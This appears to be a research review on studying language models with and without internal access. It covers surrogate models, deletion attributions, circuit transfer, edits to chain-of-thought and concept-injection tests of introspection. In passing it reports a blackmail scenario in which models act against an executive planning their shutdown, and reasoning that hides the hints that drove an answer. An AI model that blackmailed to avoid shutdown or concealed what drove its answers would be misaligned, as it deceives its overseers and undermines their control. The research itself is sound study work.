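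The experiments used BoolQ, WinoGrande, ANLI and RACE, four benchmarks with fixed sets of answers. BoolQ, the main one, consists of true-or-false questions about short passages. Its 3,270 prompts contained 27,516 segments to delete, including sentences from the instructions, the question and the passage.

| Fidelity | Value from the surrogate | Value from the target | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
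| Prediction | Log-odds for each prompt | The same | Log-probabilities |
| Attribution | Effect of each deletion on the log-odds | The same | Log-probabilities |
| Mechanistic | An internal signal for each segment | The same | Activations |
| Cross-level | An internal signal for each segment | Effect of each deletion | Log-probabilities |

For BoolQ, each kind of fidelity is an r², the squared correlation between the two lists of values. It is 1 if a straight line predicts one list perfectly from the other and 0 if a line doesn't help predict it at all. It doesn't depend on the scale of either list, which is useful here because log-odds exceed 30 in GPT-4.1 but stay below 10 in Llama 3.1-8B. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a deletion has an equally large effect in both models.

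The internal signals include how much attention each segment receives from the last position, averaged over all heads and layers. The others are the size of the change in z when the segment is deleted, and the alignment of that change with v. The medians over pairs of models on BoolQ were:

| Comparison | Two open models | Open and closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Deletion effects | 0.399 | 0.404 |
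| Average attention | 0.904 | – |
| Size of the change in z | 0.843 | – |
| Alignment of the change with v | 0.201 | – |
| One model's attention against the other's deletion effects | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| One model's alignment against the other's deletion effects | 0.254 | 0.267 |

Over all 55 pairs, the median r² was 0.718 for log-odds and 0.451 for deletion effects. Random variation explains little of the shortfall, since repeated runs showed that noise would still have allowed an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair. Shuffling the effects among segments with the same role, position and answers left an r² of 0.175, mostly because deleting the question weakens any model's answer. For passage sentences alone, the r² was 0.404, compared with 0.017 after shuffling, so the models do depend to some extent on the same evidence. Deleting single words gave much less agreement, with a median of 0.168.

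These figures leave out some of the most confident answers. The APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of "true", every variant of "false" could be missing from the list. In pairs with GPT-4.1, typically three quarters of the segments had values for both models. Filling the gaps with an extreme value lowered the median for open and closed pairs from 0.404 to 0.165, although the researchers consider the drop an artefact of the filling.

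### Agreement on answers

Chlenski and colleagues summarise the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 by saying that models which agree on the answer often disagree on why. Their own further analysis weakens this comparison. The answer to some BoolQ questions is "true" and to others "false", and two models that usually answer correctly will both have high log-odds on the first group and low log-odds on the second, which alone produces a high correlation.

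Suppose both models have average log-odds of +5 on the "true" questions and −5 on the "false" ones, with equal numbers of each. Within each group, the two models' log-odds vary independently with a variance of 4. Across all the questions, the covariance between the models is 25 and each model's variance is 29, so r² is (25/29)², or 0.74. Within either group, r² is zero. Deletion effects don't have this inflated r², because subtracting two log-odds for the same prompt removes the model's general lean towards "true" or "false".

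The researchers therefore recalculated both medians on narrower sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Log-odds | Deletion effects | Pairs where log-odds agree more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Answer is "true", both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Answer is "false", both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

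When both models answer correctly, the effects of deletions correlate more strongly between them than their confidence does. Some of the drop in the log-odds column comes from keeping only correct answers, which narrows the range and so tends to lower the correlation. The researchers present the result as a diagnostic, but it still means that the high overall figure mostly reflects the models getting the same answers. An r² of 0.5 to 0.56 for deletions leaves 44 to 50% of the variation unexplained, so the models do differ in what they rely on, even if the gap in the headline figures is poor evidence of it.

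Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94 across the 55 pairs, so the open model whose log-odds best match the target's will probably also match the target's deletion effects relatively well.

Agreement between models can also depend on the intervention. On 400 prompts from the hardest round of ANLI, the researchers replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had closely matching log-odds under these prompts, with an average r² of 0.84, but the changes that the new prompts caused hardly matched, with an r² of 0.095. An experimenter who used one model as a surrogate for the other because their predictions matched would have been wrong about how the other responds to new instructions.

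### What can be inferred about mechanism

The argument for using a surrogate goes roughly like this:

1. The open and closed models behave alike on a task.
2. Patching shows that a certain mechanism produces the behaviour in the open model.
3. So the closed model probably uses that mechanism too.

Replacing "behave alike" with "respond alike to deletions" makes the first premise stronger, but a prompt with a sentence missing is still a prompt, so perfect agreement on deletions would show only that the two models compute similar functions over a wider range of inputs. Disagreement is more informative. If deleting a sentence reverses one model's answer and leaves the other's unchanged, the models can't be running the same computation from start to finish on that prompt, though they may still share parts of it.

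Chlenski and colleagues also report what they call an access–validity inversion between methods. Attention patterns require internal access and match closely across models, but they provide almost no information about the effects of deletions, which anyone with log-probabilities can measure. The finding about attention is convincing because even Qwen 2.5-0.5B, whose predictions matched no other model's well, attended to much the same text as the larger Qwens. It is still a poor surrogate for them, so similar attention patterns are not good evidence of a shared mechanism.

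The verdict should not be extended to white-box methods in general. Recording attention only observes the model, and attention weights show where a head reads but not what it copies or what later layers do with it. The weights are also never negative, whereas deleting a sentence can push the answer either way. When the researchers ignored the direction of the effects, average attention explained about 20 per cent of the variation in their size, but only 14 per cent for passage sentences. In another model, the size of the change in z explained 42.5 per cent for passage sentences.

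Internal access does not have this weakness within a single model. There, the deletion's effect is the product of the size of the change in z, its alignment with v and the length of v, which is exact apart from the approximation for spelling variants. The attempt to predict one model's deletion effects from attention in another failed. The study did not include activation patching, steering or feature dictionaries, which it lists as future work.

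### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

An average r² can hide prompts on which a surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such prompts with Qwen 2.5-14B, the open model that best matched GPT-4o. For each prompt, they measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on the most supportive sentence in the passage. They then checked whether the same sentence was most influential for both models.

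On the third of prompts where Qwen depended most on a single sentence, GPT-4o depended most on the same sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent on the rest. In that top third, random choice would have matched GPT-4o 29 per cent of the time. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question matched it 63 per cent of the time, so a good part of the agreement can be obtained without a model. Selecting prompts this way also worked for the other five hosted models, and with Llama 3.1-8B as the surrogate instead of Qwen.

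An outsider can apply this screen without querying the target. Qwen's confidence can't replace it, because across the six targets the median match was 57 per cent on the prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61 per cent on the others. This is probably because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence.

The screen works best when the answer is "true", because one sentence of the passage usually states it. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage doesn't mention, which deleting a sentence can't isolate. The screen also does poorly on errors that the surrogate doesn't share. When a target was wrong and Qwen was right, they had the same top sentence in only 40 to 49 per cent of the selected prompts, no better than on the rest. This seriously limits its use to auditors, who often want to explain those errors.

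Another option is to build the surrogate from the closed model's own outputs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this for models including GPT-4o mini and doesn't require log-probabilities. Such a surrogate can estimate which sentences influence the target. Its internals need not resemble the target's, so patching them wouldn't show how the target works.

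### Do circuits and features transfer?

Direct comparisons of open models' internals give some idea of how often a mechanism found in one model also exists in another, but they need a baseline for how much circuits vary within one model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares the circuits that GPT-2 uses for verb agreement in two different sentences. The circuits have 712 and 754 connections, and their Jaccard overlap is only 0.126. When the circuit from one sentence was applied to the other, the probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong verb changed from 0.12 to −0.22, so GPT-2 then preferred the wrong verb. A circuit that fails to transfer between models may therefore also fail to transfer between sentences in the same model.

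Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They scored the importance of each attention head and MLP in the small model, then trained a matrix to convert these scores into scores for the large model. They tested the resulting circuits by how well they preserved the large model's behaviour across different circuit sizes. On multiple-choice questions, the best results were:

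| Models | Untrained matrix | Trained matrix | Circuit found directly in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 |

Shao and colleagues report that the transferred circuit recovered 103 per cent of the direct result in the first row and 28 to 50 per cent in the others. These percentages overstate the method's success, because an untrained matrix recovers 53 per cent in the first row and 23 per cent in the fourth. The transfer in the fourth row, from Qwen 2.5-0.5B to 1.5B, was therefore barely better than an untrained matrix, even though both models belong to the same family. The high percentage in the first row also depends on the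 direct method's poor result on the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

Broader patterns may transfer more easily than exact circuits. *Weight Patching* (2026) removes and restores the modules that matter most for following an instruction about titles, and reports the same pattern of effects in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports circuit overlaps of 0.67 to 0.82 between Llama-7B and Llama-70B, and 0.38 to 0.68 between GPT-2 and Llama. These overlaps deserve caution because most are higher than the average of 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled the sentences for a single model, and because they depend on first matching up features whose activations correlate.

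Features raise a similar problem. Researchers often extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights, and only 30 per cent of the features were shared. A feature missing from another model's dictionary may therefore still be present in that model.

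The low figure partly reflects the training method. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a modified dictionary raised sharing among the 50 top-ranked features of Llama-3.1-8B from 60 to 91 per cent but hardly changed it among the other features examined.

Training one dictionary for several models avoids having to match their features afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The shared dictionary reconstructed activations 96.6 per cent as well as separate dictionaries did. Some of the agreement between models is built in, because the training rewards features that work in every model. Accurate reconstruction also shows only that the models contain similar information, which each may use differently.

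Simple maps between the activations of different models can transfer probes and steering vectors as well as features. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) did this between small and large models with little loss, though some kinds of feature transferred better than others. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) mapped the activations of four models into a shared space and trained probes there for nine properties, such as toxicity and refusal. The same probes worked almost as well on a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B.

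Kim and colleagues selected models that were likely to succeed. They first tested how well a linear map from each candidate's activations could identify the matching text in Llama-3.2-3B, out of 4,096 possibilities. Every candidate scored at least 90 per cent or at most 5 per cent, and they kept only the high scorers. A closed model could belong to either group, and an outsider can't find out which, because the test requires the model's activations.

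## Editing a model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and they read this text back as input while they write. An experimenter who can stop a model partway, change the text and let it continue can therefore run an experiment much like activation patching without having the weights. Deleting a sentence from a prompt, by contrast, changes only what the model reads before it starts to write.

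### Two routes from question to answer

```
question ───► written reasoning ───► answer
    │                                   ▲
    └───────────────────────────────────┘
```

The upper route runs through the written reasoning. The lower route covers everything the model computes from the question without writing it down, including any computation at the positions of the reasoning tokens.

The same text always yields the same probabilities, so the answer doesn't depend on whether the model or an experimenter wrote the reasoning. Once an experimenter edits the reasoning, the text they removed no longer affects the answer.

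### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran such experiments on a 175-billion-parameter assistant at Anthropic. They used eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per question, with an average length of four sentences. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a TV, 24 per cent of those own at least four, and the model has to give the share of the whole population that owns at least four. It multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers changed the reasoning in four ways:

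1. **Truncation.** They kept none of the sentences, then the first, then the first two and so on, and asked for the answer immediately.
2. **Mistakes.** They replaced one sentence with a wrong version written by another model, then let the assistant continue. In the TV example, 24 per cent became 20. The assistant calculated 6 per cent and, as this was not an option, chose 4.67.
3. **Paraphrase.** Another model, which did not see the question, reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the assistant continued from there.
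4. **Filler.** They replaced all the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether extra tokens alone would help.

For the first two, they measured how often the answer differed from the original one, averaged over the places where they made the edit:

| Test | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
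| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The assistant's answers depended heavily on its written reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in school science. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answers but raised accuracy by only one point. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy, and replacing it with filler gave no improvement, so the gains don't seem to come from a code hidden in the wording or from the extra tokens.

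On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions directly.

In every row, mistakes changed more answers than truncation did. Truncation tests whether the model needs the rest of the text, and a mistake tests whether the text can mislead it. A model might answer "Paris" without any reasoning but answer "Lyon" after a paragraph that argues for Lyon. Some of the gap may come from chance, because the assistant wrote new text after a mistake but not after truncation.

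This difference affects how to read a score of zero. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures the causal importance of reasoning with a formula based on truncation:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of the original answer after the first k of T reasoning tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The paper takes a score of zero to mean that the answer depends only on the question. But the "Paris" model would also score zero, even though the right edit could change its answer.

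Truncation also removes useful information and interrupts the usual format. According to *CRoS* (2026), if developers reward a model for changing its answer after truncation, the model may learn to write less informative reasoning, so that its answer is closer to a guess and changes more easily. If they reward sensitivity to mistakes instead, the model explores and corrects itself less. To separate content from format, *Why2Speak* (2026) replaced the missing half of the reasoning with neutral text of the same length. The content still affected the model's decisions, but only modestly.

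### When the model corrects the edit

If a model's answer stays the same after an edit, that doesn't prove that the model ignored the text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve, including 600 from mathematics competitions. They edited each model's reasoning at five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through, and sampled eight continuations. The edits included a false mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia.

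For most problems, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. One model responded to the false fact by writing "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went on correctly. The edit changed what the model wrote next, but checking only the final answer would have shown no effect. Wikipedia text more than doubled the length of another model's reasoning. Recovery was also more likely because every model had already solved the chosen problems.

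Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, which it did not do in the 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues. Paraphrasing reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15 per cent to 7, and the models then continued in the same confident style. When the paraphrase came early, several models wrote about 60 per cent less. The four-sentence reasoning in the 2023 experiment probably contained little doubt to remove. In a related test on logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated passage near the start raised the share of problems that the models mostly got right by 20.5 percentage points.

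### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open-weight models from 2025, settle on an answer. At each step of the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: forcing the model to answer at once, applying a probe to its activations, and asking another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

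On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers and the probe were already accurate near the start, long before the text gave the answer away. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved more gradually. The researchers measured how differently accuracy rose for forced answers and for the model reading the text. A value near zero means that the two improved together:

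| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is therefore much clearer in DeepSeek-R1. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 per cent on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. These forced answers confirm that the model could already produce the answer the probe detected.

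*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found a similar division by truncating the reasoning of eight open-weight models on seven benchmarks. Late steps were mostly unnecessary when the model had determined the answer early, but on tasks that needed more computation, truncation removed useful steps. How much an answer depends on written reasoning therefore varies with the model and the task, and these results may not hold for the closed models that now lead the benchmarks.

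### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Forcing a model to answer immediately can hide the importance of a plan, because the model has no chance to carry it out. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that the answer is 20, because each of the five digits takes four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

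In sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal instead. This greatly raises its chance of eventually reaching 19, but if it has to answer straight after that sentence, it still gets the problem wrong. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning:

1. Keep everything before a chosen sentence, let the model write a new sentence and continue to an answer, and repeat this 100 times.
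2. Keep the chosen sentence as well, and sample 100 continuations from there.
3. From the first group, keep only the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning, as judged by a model that turns sentences into vectors.
4. Compare the distributions of answers in the two groups:

Importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the model is right 80 per cent of the time after the original sentence and 40 per cent after a different one. The original sentence's importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38. If half of the new sentences reworded the original and the researchers kept them, the model would be right 60 per cent of the time instead of 40, and the divergence would fall to 0.10.

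The comparison is a randomised experiment. Once the earlier text is fixed, the next sentence depends only on the random numbers used in sampling, so nothing else can make the two groups differ systematically.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 20 pieces of reasoning about ten mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were the most important. When the researchers forced the model to answer, calculations ranked highest. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but an earlier plan often makes the model almost certain to do that calculation.

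Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through later sentences. The researchers isolated the direct effect of one sentence on another by blocking all attention to the earlier one, which requires access to the model's internals. The two methods agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, though they partly measure different things.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The reasoning averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A continuation would average about half the length of the full reasoning, so sampling 100 from every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens per piece of reasoning.

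### Edits the model would not have written

A common objection to handwritten edits is that the model would never have written that text at that point. Its response may then show how it handles strange text rather than how it normally reasons. Zero ablation has a similar problem, because it can set an activation to a value it never otherwise takes.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a scenario in which a company's AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, for instance by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other models or other runs of the same model all had little effect on the outcome.

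The researchers then had the model write many candidate sentences for the same place in its reasoning and picked those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects than handwritten sentences, and in some cases the blackmail stopped altogether. Handwritten edits can therefore make the model seem less dependent on its reasoning than it is. The chosen sentences may also have differed in other ways, such as fitting the details of the story better, so doubt or ethics may not explain the whole effect.

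Another problem with removing a sentence is that the model may express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing plans had larger effects. The researchers don't rule out a role for self-preservation, since the activations may represent it even when the text doesn't mention it.

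Resampling addresses the objection only for text the model sometimes writes. An experimenter who wants to know how the model responds to an error it never makes still has to insert that error.

### Hints that change the answer

Other experiments change the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the change. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions with a misleading cue. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the right answer to every worked example was "(A)". Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across 13 tasks, and only one of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the cue.

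Claude was asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without a cue, it wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. When a cue pointed to "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf.

Reasoning models mention such cues more often, but far from always. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. A model that had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

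Young repeated the design on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, and each hint supported a wrong answer chosen at random. The hints changed between 20 and 45 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Among the changed answers, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The hint's effect on the answer is easy to establish because the experimenter controls whether the hint appears and which answer it suggests. Choosing the suggested answer at random prevents the hints from favouring wrong answers that the model tends to give anyway. This part requires only setting the prompt and reading the answer, so it works on closed models.

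Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is harder to interpret, partly because the average effect doesn't show which individual answers the hint changed. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer in 5 per cent of runs without a hint and 25 per cent with one. Up to a fifth of the wrong answers given with the hint may have nothing to do with it, and in those cases reasoning that leaves the hint out would be correct. Young reduced this problem by turning off random sampling and counting only answers that differed from a run without the hint.

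The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young ran two classifiers on the same reasoning. One counted keyword matches as acknowledgements and sent only unclear cases to a panel of language models, while the other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Cases | Keywords and panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.6 | 69.7 |
| A professor favours the answer | 97.3 | 53.9 |
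| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. Young's figure of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 is also far above the 39 per cent reported in 2025, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the classifier was broader.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) found that in 55.4 per cent of cases where a model followed a hint, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8 per cent, they appeared in neither. Anyone with access only to the answers would have found no mention of the hint in either group.

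### Reasoning that carries a hint without mentioning it

Macar and colleagues separated the two routes from question to answer by moving reasoning between prompts. They found 40 questions on which a hint, in the form of a professor's supposed opinion, made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt and inserted the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

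In mediation notation, inserting the complete reasoning gives Y(0, M(1)), the outcome with the original prompt and the reasoning from the changed prompt. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of this reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual, with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in reasoning written with a hint.

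These texts strongly affect the answer but omit something that helped produce them. An edit can show that a sentence changed the answer without showing that the sentence describes the computation that produced it. In *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a post about the 2023 paper, Turpin similarly says that the process that produces the explanation is still a black box. Claude 3.5 Haiku also described how it adds incorrectly, although it gave that description after answering.

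If an edit leaves the answer unchanged, that doesn't show the reasoning is inaccurate. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the answer is settled may still be accurate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and retests such cases by replacing the whole text with three dots. If the answer changes, the paper counts the reasoning as faithful. This is reasonable if "faithful" means that the model used the text, but the transplanted reasoning shows that a model can use a text that conceals an important cause.

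An experimenter can know part of what caused a model's answer by writing it into the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, sampling 100 responses to each of 50 questions with and without an inserted hint. The hints changed the answers, but the models rarely reported this.

### What remains possible on closed models

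| Experiment | What it requires | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a hint's effect on the answer | Changing the prompt | Open and closed models |
| Checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint | Reading the full reasoning | Open-weight models, and closed ones that show it |
| Truncating, corrupting, paraphrasing, transplanting or resampling the reasoning | Writing part of the reasoning and letting the model continue | Open-weight models |
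| Applying probes or blocking attention to a sentence | Activations | Open-weight models |

The experiments in the third row don't require access to the weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model could offer them through an API if it let users supply the start of the reasoning. They can't be run on the newest Claude and Gemini models because of restrictions on prefills and edited reasoning.

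An outsider can still paste edited reasoning into a prompt as ordinary text. On a model that always reasons, this doesn't control the mediator, because the model writes new reasoning before it answers. GPT-6 Sol should allow a closer substitute, since users can turn its reasoning off and read log-probabilities. A researcher could ask it to work through a problem in its visible answer, paste back a truncated version of that work, and measure how the log-odds between two final answers change. This would repeat the 2023 truncation test on a current closed model, but it would not test the reasoning the model writes when its reasoning mode is on.

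## Injected concepts and hidden objectives: with and without internal access

Researchers who edit a model's written reasoning can read the text before and after the edit. Checking what a model says about its own activations is harder, because the researchers have to know what the activations contained. Anthropic's researchers could tell that Claude 3.5 Haiku described its addition wrongly only because they had traced the addition inside the network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead put a known concept into a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The work was first published in October 2025, alongside Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

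### Adding a concept to the activations

For the word "dust", the procedure is:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and record the residual stream at one layer, just before the answer begins.
2. Subtract the average of the same recording for other words. The remaining vector, v, represents "dust".
3. Start a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
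4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, add a multiple of v to the residual stream at the same layer.

This injection adds a vector to the existing activation, whereas a patch replaces the activation. The new conversation never mentions dust, so the concept can reach the answer only through that vector.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A trial counted as a success if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the word. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by writing "dust" for no apparent reason, reading its own text and inferring that someone had interfered.

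Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the nine production models that Lindsey tested reported a thought, though the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The 20 per cent figure comes from the best layer, about two thirds of the way up the network, and one of the two best injection strengths, so a fresh test might give a slightly lower rate.

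Most trials failed. After a weak injection, the model usually reported nothing. After a very strong one, the concept dominated the answer or the text became garbled. Sometimes the model denied the injection while showing its effects, as when it wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey tested several less interesting explanations for the successes:

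| Possible explanation | Test | Result in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors make any answer more affirmative | Inject them during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no" | No increase in "yes" |
| The model reports a thought to get a chance to use the word | Invite it to discuss any concept it likes if it detects nothing | It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials |
| Any disturbance would do | Inject random vectors | 9 reports in 100 trials, at a size that matches a much stronger concept injection |
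| The prompt suggests the answer | Ask only whether the model is experiencing anything unusual | "Yes" rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers pointed to the concept |

The ability also depends on post-training. None of the models that were only pretrained had more correct detections than false alarms. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported injected thoughts when there were none.

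### Why testing a self-report takes write access

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must run through the inside of the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, so just outputting "dust" when that concept is injected is not enough.

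Suppose someone without internal access sends a prompt about the sea and asks the model what it is thinking about. The answer "the ocean" may be accurate, but the model could have produced it from the prompt. A probe might confirm that the activations represent the ocean, but it wouldn't show that the answer depends on that representation. Someone who can write to the activations can test this by changing the representation while keeping the prompt the same. If the answer changes, it depends on the representation.

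In another experiment, Lindsey began Opus 4.1's answer with the word "bread", where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called the word an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that point, the model accepted the same word as intended. An outsider whose interface accepts prefills could do the first run but not the second, which requires access to the activations.

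Even write access doesn't establish the last of the four conditions, and Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence for it. A correct report may also include details the model made up, such as a thought "feeling" artificial. Injection puts the network into states it may never enter in ordinary use, so the success rate doesn't show how reliable its everyday self-reports are.

### Open models and a simpler explanation

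Only Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Opus 4.1, but anyone with enough hardware can try it on an open model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a replication with 821 concepts on a Qwen model and a Llama model. Both models often reported an injection, and neither did so in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). They sometimes named the right concept, but often detected the injection and guessed the wrong one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts.

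A model's text alone may understate what happens inside it. In the Qwen and Llama study, the odds of "yes" against "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher after an injection than in the controls. The paper describes a suppression effect, in which this lean towards "yes" doesn't always reach the final answer. Someone who read only the answers would have counted the trials where it didn't as failures.

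*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections and asks whether a model does this by representing its own state or by responding to something irregular in its processing and then reporting that. Lindsey's random vectors somewhat fit the second possibility, since they had no known meaning but occasionally produced a report.

Irregularity alone can't explain how a model names the right concept, but ordinary steering might. Suppose an unusual activation makes "yes" more likely, and the added vector makes the word "dust" more likely, as such vectors usually do. The model would say yes, then name dust, and so pass all of Lindsey's grading criteria without representing "dust" as a thought of its own. Lindsey concedes that the mechanism could be shallow and narrow. To test this, researchers would have to trace the components that produce the "yes" and those that produce the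 word, then ablate each set separately.

A higher detection score is not necessarily better evidence of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a study by Rivera and Africa (2026), who trained a Qwen model to recognise steering and reached 95.5 per cent detection with no false alarms. The training may have built a mechanism for this one task, so the result shows that a model can learn to detect steering but doesn't show whether the original model could.

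### The case for wider access in 2024

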